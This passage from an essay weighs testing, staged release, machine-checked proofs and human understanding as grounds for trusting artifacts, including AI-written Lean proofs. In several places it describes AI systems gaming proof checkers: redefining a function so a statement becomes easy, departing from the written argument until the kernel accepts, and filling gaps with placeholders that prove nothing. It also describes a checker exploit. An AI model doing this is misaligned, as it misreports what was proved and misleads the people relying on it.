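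### Three million trials for one in a million

Suppose an artifact fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run one time in twenty. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the answer is

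p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show at the same confidence that it is below 1 in a million, she needs about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

Drugs need monitoring after approval because trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million patients would suffer about 1,000 cases.

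The trials also have to resemble actual use. Repeating one test a million times provides almost no evidence about other inputs, and the rule gives false assurance if someone has tuned the artifact to pass the tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program reliable at one site may be unreliable at another, and that nobody knows how to convert the reliability figure for one site into a figure for the other.

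Their main concern was software that must almost never fail. Civil aviation requires critical systems to suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extravagant than it sounds, because at that rate a single system still has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester should believe if she starts with no idea how reliable a program is and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. They found that the probability of its running for another t hours is

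t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours and about a 91% chance of failing within the next 10,000. Testers could conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another billion hours only after it had run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the frequent ones show up first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.6 times, from 289 to 1,054 units, but this took nearly 12 times as much testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

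Testers can draw stronger conclusions if they have good reason to trust the program before they start, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that they usually have one. On similar assumptions, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten still has a one in twelve chance of failing next time. Teams can write two versions of a program and run them side by side, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Bridge builders can allow a safety margin, since a bridge that holds twice the expected load will also hold the expected load. Software has no general equivalent, because a slight change in input can make it behave completely differently.

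Littlewood and Strigini, looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), thought their message still held. Fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but confidence in the results depends on whether the simulation is accurate and can recognise a failure. They denied having set a fixed limit on what tests can show, since the limit varies with the system and the available evidence. They suggested that society could openly accept a weaker requirement for some systems, at least early in their working lives.

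### Limiting what a failure can do

Someone who cannot show that an artifact fails rarely enough can still limit how many people depend on it when it fails. This is the best reply to Littlewood and Strigini, and the 3/n rule makes it fairly precise. If an artifact has worked n times without failing, its failure rate is probably below 3/n, so the next n uses should bring at most about three failures on average. An organisation that only doubles the total number of uses at each stage therefore keeps the expected failures at each stage to about three, even if nobody knows how the artifact works. Growing tenfold raises that to about 30. Doubling is still quick, since ten doublings turn a thousand uses into about a million.

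Staged release also tests the artifact in real use, although the first users may be unusually careful or have unusually simple needs. The arithmetic does not hold if failures stay hidden until after the next stage has begun, if one fault can strike everywhere at once, or if people cannot undo the change. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. A staged release would probably have confined the damage to a small fraction of the computers.

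A hospital that replaces a procedure with an unexplained one can fall back on the old procedure only if its staff still know how to do it. Aviation authorities deal with a similar problem by making pilots fly regularly without the autopilot. Software specialists raised this example in July 2026 when they discussed their own reliance on AI.

*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a conference in Germany. One participant said they could accept things without fully understanding them if the "blast radius", the extent of the possible damage, was more or less bounded. The group broadly agreed that more critical decisions should get more scrutiny, and took criticality to combine uncertainty with the cost of changing course. Another participant thought people could remain fully responsible for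 a component without knowing how it worked inside, as long as it was contained and its properties could be measured from outside.

Other participants insisted on understanding every decision, and the group did not settle the disagreement. They also worried about "cognitive debt", the gradual loss of understanding as people approve AI-made decisions without thinking them through. This loss makes the policy harder to apply, because people must know what else depends on a component to estimate the blast radius. The discussion is evidence of how some specialists think, but not of how well their policy works. Of the 18 people who filled in a questionnaire, 12 were academics, and five used AI tools only occasionally.

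### The daughters of the women who took the drug

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971 to prevent miscarriage. An estimated five to ten million people in the United States took it or were exposed to it in the womb. In 1971 doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a vaginal cancer that hardly ever occurs at that age. The mothers of seven had taken DES while pregnant with them. About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed this cancer, and many more had trouble conceiving or carrying a child.

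Doctors who prescribed DES believed that low hormone levels caused miscarriages and that DES would correct them. Because they had this explanation, and it was wrong, DES is not a simple case of doctors relying on tests and overlooking a mechanism. In 1953 a trial of about 1,600 women in Chicago found that those who took DES lost no fewer pregnancies than those who took a placebo, but doctors kept prescribing it for another 18 years. If they had followed London's advice and trusted the trial over the theory, most of the later exposure would not have happened.

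If DES *had* prevented miscarriages, though, testing would have served those families badly. The trial measured pregnancy outcomes, but the cancer appeared in daughters, usually 15 to 20 years later. Even if researchers had followed the roughly 400 exposed daughters that long, at a risk of 1 in 1,000 they would have had only about a one-in-three chance of seeing even one case. The Boston doctors made the connection because the cancer was so rare in young women. The same number of extra cases of a common disease might have gone unnoticed.

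Staged release would not have helped much either. A cautious programme that doubled the number of patients every year would have grown about a thousandfold in ten years, before most of the affected daughters had fallen ill. Stopping the drug then could not have undone their exposure. As with cyanide from badly prepared manioc, a short period without visible harm was weak evidence about later harm. A stage can limit such damage only if it lasts longer than the harm takes to appear, and few organisations would wait 20 years between stages.

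Testers also need some idea of what to look for. By the end of the 1930s, experiments had shown that oestrogens given to pregnant rats could deform the reproductive organs of their young. This gave doctors a reason to examine the children as well as count the births, even though the experiments did not predict the cancer or explain how it would arise.

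## The case for relying on a machine-checked proof

Unlike a series of tests, a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to try. But proofs can contain mistakes, and an AI system can write one too long for anyone to read. Supporters of machine-checked proof therefore use a simple program to check proofs. They argue that if the program accepts a proof, people can use the result without trusting the author or following the argument.

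### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. An author gives Lean a statement and a proof object, which contains the whole argument.

For example, a Lean proof that the square of an odd number is odd is a procedure. Its input is evidence that n is odd, which consists of a number k and a proof that n = 2k + 1. It returns the same kind of evidence for n², which consists of the number 2k² + 2k and a proof that n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The proof object is this procedure written out in full.

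A small program called the *kernel* reads the proof object and works out what each piece proves. If one piece proves that A implies B and another proves A, the kernel accepts their combination as a proof of B. If the second piece proves something else, the kernel rejects the proof. At the end it checks that the result matches the statement to be proved. These checks don't depend on how the author found the proof, so a language model can guess, try approaches that fail and misdescribe its own argument, and a correct kernel will still reject any step that doesn't follow.

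The trusted base consists mainly of the kernel, the definitions the statement depends on, and Lean's three standard axioms. Most of the definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library with over 700 contributors. Thomas Hales, in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), says Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

Before AI systems wrote long proofs, mathematicians were already using Lean to verify proofs beyond their own understanding. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, so a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to slides from the developers of Lean (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

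The main obstacle to machine-checked proofs used to be the labour of writing them. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 person-years and ran to 500,000 lines. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, also took about 20 person-years and required 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

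### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Someone who read a page a minute for eight hours a day would need almost a year and a half to finish.

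The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum converges when the real part of s is above 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part ½. Their location helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

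Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to judge such a proof in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He was mainly thinking of 722 papers that OpenAI had published in October, many of them with Lean code. He listed four questions:

- Does the formal statement mean what people take it to mean?
- Does the code compile?
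- Does it prove that statement and not a different one?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib checked all four points within about a day. In a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they declared "full confidence" in the proof.

They did not have to rely on Alpöge for the statement, because Mathlib already had one. It came with the project behind *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In ordinary notation, it reads:

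For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

ζ has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) an arbitrary value. If that value were zero, the statement would be false without the condition s ≠ 1, for a reason that has nothing to do with prime numbers. Experts in Lean and in number theory had gone over the statement carefully. The same project had also proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong.

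Compiling the code took a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof earlier in the year, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. For the Riemann proof, Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted his progress on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled without an error. By the next day dozens of people had also compiled them and got the same exported proof.

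The code could still have proved the wrong statement. An author, or an AI system under pressure to succeed, could give the name "zeta function" to a different function for which the hypothesis is easy to prove. The volunteers guarded against this by writing the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of the program con-leche, then compared that statement with the one Alpöge's code proves, and both found that they matched.

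To look for an exploited kernel bug, the volunteers exported the proof as a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes. Lean source can run other programs while it compiles, so malicious code could in principle interfere with the checking, but a data file can't. They gave the export to several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Sutherland's log shows how quickly the results came in on the first day:

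| Check | Result on 20 November (UTC) |
| --- | --- |
| Compiling all 175,187 files | finished at 16:43, no errors |
| Lean's own kernel, rerun on every file | finished about 18:17, no rejections |
| nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust | accepted the export at 19:05, after 28 minutes |
| con-leche, a checker with its own proof of correctness | accepted the export at 21:19, after about 3 minutes |
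| lean4lean, another independent checker | accepted every file by about 21:55 |

The checking ran into a few problems. Lean4lean could not finish checking five files until Sutherland raised its step limit. The older version of con-leche that came with Lean could not check the proof because it did not support one kind of definition used there. Comparator was still running that evening.

A sceptic might reasonably object to Sutherland running his checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that had helped write the proof. But he published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands to repeat the checks, and other people reached the same result without him.

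### What people still have to read

People can know that the theorem is true without reading the 17 million lines, but someone still has to read the statement. Buzzard uses a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a statement can be wrong. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

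This particular mistake would do little damage, since nobody could prove the false statement. A misstatement that is true and easy to prove is more dangerous. If somebody had accidentally defined a zeta function that was never zero, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true, and every proof checker would accept a very short proof of it.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is short and rests on a library that people had already reviewed. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

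That evidence only helps detect definitions that are too narrow. If the definitions left out a group, the classification would be false, and the system should have failed to prove it. But if a definition let in objects that don't belong on the list, the theorem would be weaker, and the proof would still succeed.

Sometimes the Lean code is not even meant to state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw it attached to a paper could easily assume that it did.

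### When the checker is wrong

Proof checkers sometimes have bugs that could let a false proof through. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few of these bugs for years. Then AI models became good at finding them, and in 2026 there was a short spike in the number found in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Some people worried that an AI system would find it easier to exploit a bug than to write a difficult proof, but Breitner has not seen one do so unless somebody asked it to.

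The usual defence against a bug in one checker is to run several and hope that they don't share it. Lean's developers now compare 36 checkers in the Kernel Arena. This helps, but independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, as Littlewood and Strigini noted about safety-critical software. It also wouldn't help if Lean's logic itself were faulty, because every checker that implemented the logic faithfully would accept the same false proofs.

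Breitner wanted a checker that could justify its results in ordinary set theory. His first attempt, begun with Claude in July, translated each Lean expression into a set. Whenever the checker accepted an expression e as a proof of a statement t, it also had to show that the set for e is a member of the set for t. A false statement corresponds to the empty set, so nothing could count as a proof of it. The program handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he dropped it because it was too slow.

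His later program, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false proof, so its individual runs need no separate justification. The guarantee assumes, as most of mathematics does, that set theory is consistent. Somebody also has to check con-leche's proof of correctness, and the computer that runs it could malfunction. Even then, a faulty Riemann proof would pass only if nanoda, lean4lean and Lean's own kernel also accepted it.

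Other bugs lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes one in Lean's code for extracting part of a text. For a request for one character at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. An author could use both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed the usual indications that a proof had passed.

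The trick can be detected because it works only if the author tells Lean to trust the compiled program, which Lean then lists as an extra axiom. The bug affected the version of Lean that Alpöge used, but Sutherland's audit found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. So the Riemann proof cannot have used this trick, although the approval marks alone would not have shown this.

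Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but it assumes the theorem was stated correctly.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a more general doubt in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and says he does not *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He is right that most people who accept the Riemann proof are relying on other people and their programs. But mathematicians already rely on each other for most of the theorems they use, and here a doubter can repeat the check. Sutherland's instructions call for about 100 gigabytes of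 memory, which is a lot, but hardly compares with learning most of modern number theory. (Whether a proof that teaches nobody anything is good enough for mathematics is a separate complaint.)

### A checked theorem next to an unchecked argument

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time, when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof. Many readers would assume that the Lean proof confirms the written one.

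Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it need not. They begin with the school exercise of proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true, but the argument they had asked it to translate was still wrong.

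They then found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean proof in the Navier–Stokes work. One step of the written proof solves an equation with a given source term and bounds the derivatives of the solution. The paper bounds m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the source, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The difference comes from an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers, whose terms shrink as the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and as the inverse fourth power in Lean. The sum converges for any inverse power above the second, so the paper's bound looks right, but Lean did not check it.

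The other mismatch concerns the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The Lean bound contains a quantity that the paper's version lacks, and the Lean proof derives the bound by a different method. Neither difference is surprising, because AI systems that produce such proofs keep revising their Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and nothing rewards them for staying close to the written text. If the text contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

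Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But their work undermines the inference from "Lean accepted a proof of this theorem" to "the argument in the paper is sound". Readers who need only the theorem can ignore the mismatch, but anyone who wants to use the bound with m + 4 derivatives in another problem has to check it as they would any other published argument.

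They also argue that no computer program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, and people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code. The three of them did this but found it slow and delicate work. Alpöge's release avoided the problem because it had no written argument to compare.

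### Proving that programs will not crash

The same method works for software, where the theorem is about what a program does. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total 180 million lines.

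The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of odd inputs. Each library comes with small test programs that pass these inputs to its functions to check for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications. Each proof covers every input up to a set size, rather than only the inputs a test tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the limit is 64 megabytes and that the proofs establish a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

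The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no one could test them all. The 3/n rule is also little help against an attacker, who picks the worst input instead of a random one. A proof solves both problems because it covers every one of those inputs.

Trying to prove a program safe also exposes its bugs, because the proof can't be completed where the program can fail. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that earlier tests had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its memory.

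The guarantee is still narrow. It covers only 239 test programs and the library functions they call. It also applies only to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few phones or servers use, so most people run a different compiled version. And a program can exit normally with the wrong answer, so a library that ignored its input and did nothing would pass.

Claude proved the stronger result that zlib, the Linux kernel's data compression code, follows the published standard for its format. This was possible because people had already agreed in writing on what the code should do.

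### Why programs are harder to specify than theorems

A theorem is about whatever its definitions describe, so if the zeta function is defined correctly, nothing outside mathematics can make the Riemann hypothesis false. A program, however, runs on a physical machine, under an operating system, for people who want something from it. To prove anything about the program, somebody first has to describe all of this mathematically, and the proof applies only to that description.

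Most earlier work verified a program's source code and trusted the compiler that turns it into machine instructions, but compilers have bugs. Newer projects prove properties of the compiled program instead. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that this greatly reduces what people must trust, because it removes the compiler and lets one model of the processor serve many programming languages. His company sells security work, but the independent programmer Alperen Keles makes the same point in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Keles adds that the trusted part is still huge, because people must also get the models of the processor and of Linux right.

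*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal, in which about 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model. The proofs establish, among other things, that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. People have to trust only about one line for every 250 lines of proof. But 26,000 lines is a long document, and an AI system drafted the specifications under human guidance, so whoever approves them has to read carefully.

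Models also leave things out. If a model records the result of each instruction but not how long it takes, a proof about that model cannot rule out an attack that works out a secret key from how long the program takes to run. No model of Signal's code covers someone reading messages over the owner's shoulder.

The purpose of a program can be harder still to write down. Suppose somebody specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. They also have to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input, which is obvious once someone points it out. Sorting is one of the simplest things software does, and few people could list everything they expect of a more complex program, such as a hospital's prescription system.

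Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise one of the company's own software tools and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this a success at finding bugs, but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the specification and the model. They have a commercial interest in this claim because their company sells help with those choices, but the Signal and OSS-Fuzz projects both support it.

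Keles wants people to say which properties of a program have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified". He points out that even CompCert, a verified compiler, and seL4, a verified operating system kernel, had bugs despite extensive expert review. He thinks formal verification suits databases, which have clear rules, much better than user interfaces, which nobody has a formula for.

An adopter who has a certificate doesn't need to trust the author, but still needs to know what could go wrong. If Henrich's imaginary mother had written down "no bitter taste" as her specification, a flawless proof could have shown that her shortened recipe met it, even though the recipe left cyanide in the food.

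## The case for requiring human understanding first

The strictest position on adoption is that people should wait until somebody can explain why an artifact works. Its defenders include philosophers, a law professor and safety engineers, who give different reasons. They also mean different things by "understanding", so an argument for requiring one kind may give little support for requiring another.

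### What a proof gives its readers

In December 2026, soon after several independent programs had accepted the Riemann proof, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede explained in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* why many mathematicians were unhappy with it. They argued that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, people could prove a new theorem only if they grasped the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then learn those ideas and use them elsewhere. A proof also gives its readers a "non-testimonial" reason for belief, one that doesn't depend on anybody's word. Mathematicians take many results on trust, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone.

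In Proofs and Prompts, Friedman uses an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can cross a circle at most twice. Someone who doubts this can try to picture a line that crosses it three times, and failing will convince them without anyone having to vouch for the result.

A machine check gives a different kind of reason, because a checker applies rules to symbols and intelligibility plays no part in it. This may be a better reason than a human referee's approval, but it leaves readers relying on other people's programs, and they cannot replace it with a reason of their own by working harder. (Alpöge has since admitted that his figure of 250,000 pages for the written proof was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still four months of reading at a page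 a minute.)

De Toffoli (2024) argues in *Proofs for a Price* that people make mistakes when checking proofs and need help. OpenAI's October papers support her view. Buzzard reports on Xena that a sign error has already forced the retraction of three of the papers that came without Lean code. De Toffoli also accepts that people may often rely on testimony alone. But in an earlier paper, *A Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, she points out that not everyone can do this, because if everyone believed a theorem on someone else's word, nobody would have an argument for it.

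Duede himself has defended the view that a machine can supply the argument. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) discuss the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took over a month. Some philosophers concluded that the theorem rested on an experiment, because believing it meant believing that the computer was reliable.

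Duede and Davey disagree, and follow the philosopher Tyler Burge in comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning can use it in the afternoon without testing her memory, and her theorem doesn't become a claim about her brain. Her justification is the reasoning she remembers, though she would lose it if she found that she had misremembered. Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way because they knew exactly what it did at every step. They could not have relied in this way on a neural network, even one that had never misjudged a map, because nobody would have known what procedure it was following. Mathematicians could still rely on a transparent proof checker to verify a proof that an opaque network had written and no human could survey.

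This weakens the complaint about testimony. On this view, someone who knows how a Lean kernel works has more than testimony for the Riemann hypothesis. Everybody else still depends on testimony, as they do for most hand-checked proofs. De Toffoli and Duede's remaining objection is that the ideas are lost, so nobody can pass them on or reuse them. Many mathematicians feel this loss strongly. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with William Thurston's remark that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding". But an engineer who only needs the theorem has little reason to wait for clarity, and Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science.

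Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, go further, arguing that a language model's proof lacks properly mathematical justification even after humans have checked it. That seems too strong, because it is hard to see why a proof's origin should matter once a mathematician has read it and can defend every step.

### Intellectual debt

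Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, made a more practical argument in 2019. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean a shortcut that saves work now but makes software harder to change later. Zittrain said that people who adopt answers without explanations take on *intellectual debt*. He worried about what happens when a society has a great many of these debts at once. He did not object to every one, since medicine has used some treatments for decades without an explanation and eventually found explanations for others.

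Suppose doctors use 100 drugs that nobody can explain, each of which has passed its own trial. These drugs form 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far too many to test separately. An explanation can replace many of those trials. A doctor who knows that one drug blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down another can predict a dangerous build-up before any patient takes both.

Zittrain's best-known example involves two booksellers on Amazon. In 2011, one seller's program set the price of a book about flies at 0.9983 times the other seller's price, while the other's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until a copy cost more than $23 million. Each rule fits on one line, but the sellers could have understood their own programs perfectly and still not foreseen this, because they also needed to know what their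 programs would interact with. The example supports Zittrain's worry about interactions, but it only weakly supports the idea that explaining each artifact separately would remove the danger.

People who adopt a result before understanding it may also never go back to explain it. Bessis describes presenting what he considers his best theorem as an informal remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He never wrote the proof, and hoped that some younger mathematician would. He now thinks that by claiming the result he removed anyone's incentive to write it up. A working AI-made artifact could discourage explanation in the same way, although the 48-multiplication method didn't, and mathematicians kept studying it after its release.

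Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, is concerned about losing the people who could later work out the missing explanations. Automated water plants still employ engineers who understand water chemistry, because some day the automation will fail in a way its designers did not foresee. Park's example from mathematics is an AI-made disproof, announced in May 2026, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One research team used an automated system to translate the argument into the language of the proof checker Lean. Lean's libraries lacked the number theory the argument needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted although they proved nothing. Another team finished a translation only by assuming the two deepest results the argument relied on. Only someone who knows the subject can judge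 how much such a machine-checked proof is worth. Park still wants AI systems to state their most important claims in machine-checkable form, and treats machine checking and human expertise as complementary.

### Examining the person who decides

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing a good one used to show that the writers understood the system. But an AI system can now produce a coherent safety case for people who don't, and they may be in a hurry to approve it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, therefore propose to examine the person who decides whether to deploy an advanced AI system. They want that person to understand four things:

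- the safety justification, including its claims, arguments and evidence
- the system and the surroundings in which it will operate
- the decision, including what it is for and what follows if it is wrong
- why this is the right decision to be facing, and not some alternative

Failure on the last point undermines the other three, because somebody can master every detail and still answer the wrong question.

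For each of the four, the decision-maker has to show that she can trace the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict how the case would change if some evidence weakened, challenge it, and say how she would revise it. In one proposed test, she defends the case without AI help. In another, she has to find the flaw in a plausible argument from an AI system.

Nobody can reconstruct every part of a complicated safety case, so Barrett and colleagues also allow "warranted deference". A decision-maker may rely on other people's understanding if she knows what their part contributes to the case and can say why she trusts them. She also keeps a register of everything she doesn't understand, recording how large each gap is and whether her decision depends on it. If it does, she must close the gap, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

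A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They found serious objections to their original plan that they could not answer. They then widened their analysis to include how the company develops and tests its software, added controls, and narrowed the decision to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Team members also admitted gaps in their understanding when they had to write statements about it, even though they had built the safety case themselves. But they devised the tests without taking them. The trial therefore shows that people can carry out much of the procedure and use it to find problems, but not that people who pass the tests make better decisions.

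Barrett and colleagues also leave open how far deference may go. A chief executive might defer to a technical director, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. If the engineers rely on an AI system's analysis, the chain may end with nobody who understands, which is the regress De Toffoli described.

Asking the AI system to explain itself won't necessarily help. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. People judged better when they had something to check, such as a source. Lumbroso proposes recording every important decision with the condition that would have reversed it. A second reader should then be able to predict from the record what the system would do if circumstances changed.

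### Mechanism, limits and evidence

How much somebody needs to understand varies with the person, the subject and the purpose, as Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, point out. A materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things about it. People who call for understanding often run together three different demands:

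| What users should understand | General anaesthesia | The Riemann proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mechanism: why does it work? | Researchers know some of the proteins involved but disagree about how the drugs cause unconsciousness | Nobody has given a readable account of the main ideas |
| The limits: where will it fail or do harm? | Anaesthetists know the doses, the danger signs and many risky combinations | The statement says exactly what the theorem covers |
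| The evidence: why believe that it works, and what remains untested? | Doctors have trials and a very long record of use | Several programs accepted the proof, and experts reviewed the statement |

De Toffoli and Duede's argument supports only the demand to understand the mechanism, which for a proof means the ideas that make the theorem true. Zittrain's argument is mainly about limits. An explanation is one way to learn them, and the only practical way when there are too many combinations to test. Barrett and colleagues mostly ask that people understand the limits and the evidence. In one example from their register, a decision-maker doesn't know how a particular test works internally. Barrett and colleagues see no problem with this as long as her decision depends only on the test's result.

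*Justifiability and AI* (2026) defends settling for evidence instead of understanding. It distinguishes the reasons a system produced an output from the reasons the output is good, and concludes that people can trust a model if they have reasons of the second kind, even when nobody can explain the model. Barrett and colleagues would presumably add that somebody has to be able to assess those reasons.

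Understanding how something works is still valuable because it can reveal limits that tests have missed. But people can be confident in a wrong explanation, as the doctors who prescribed DES were, so a rule that required only an explanation would have allowed the drug. Decision-makers with a bad theory would find it harder to meet a requirement that they be able to make correct predictions.

### Would this have forbidden anaesthesia?

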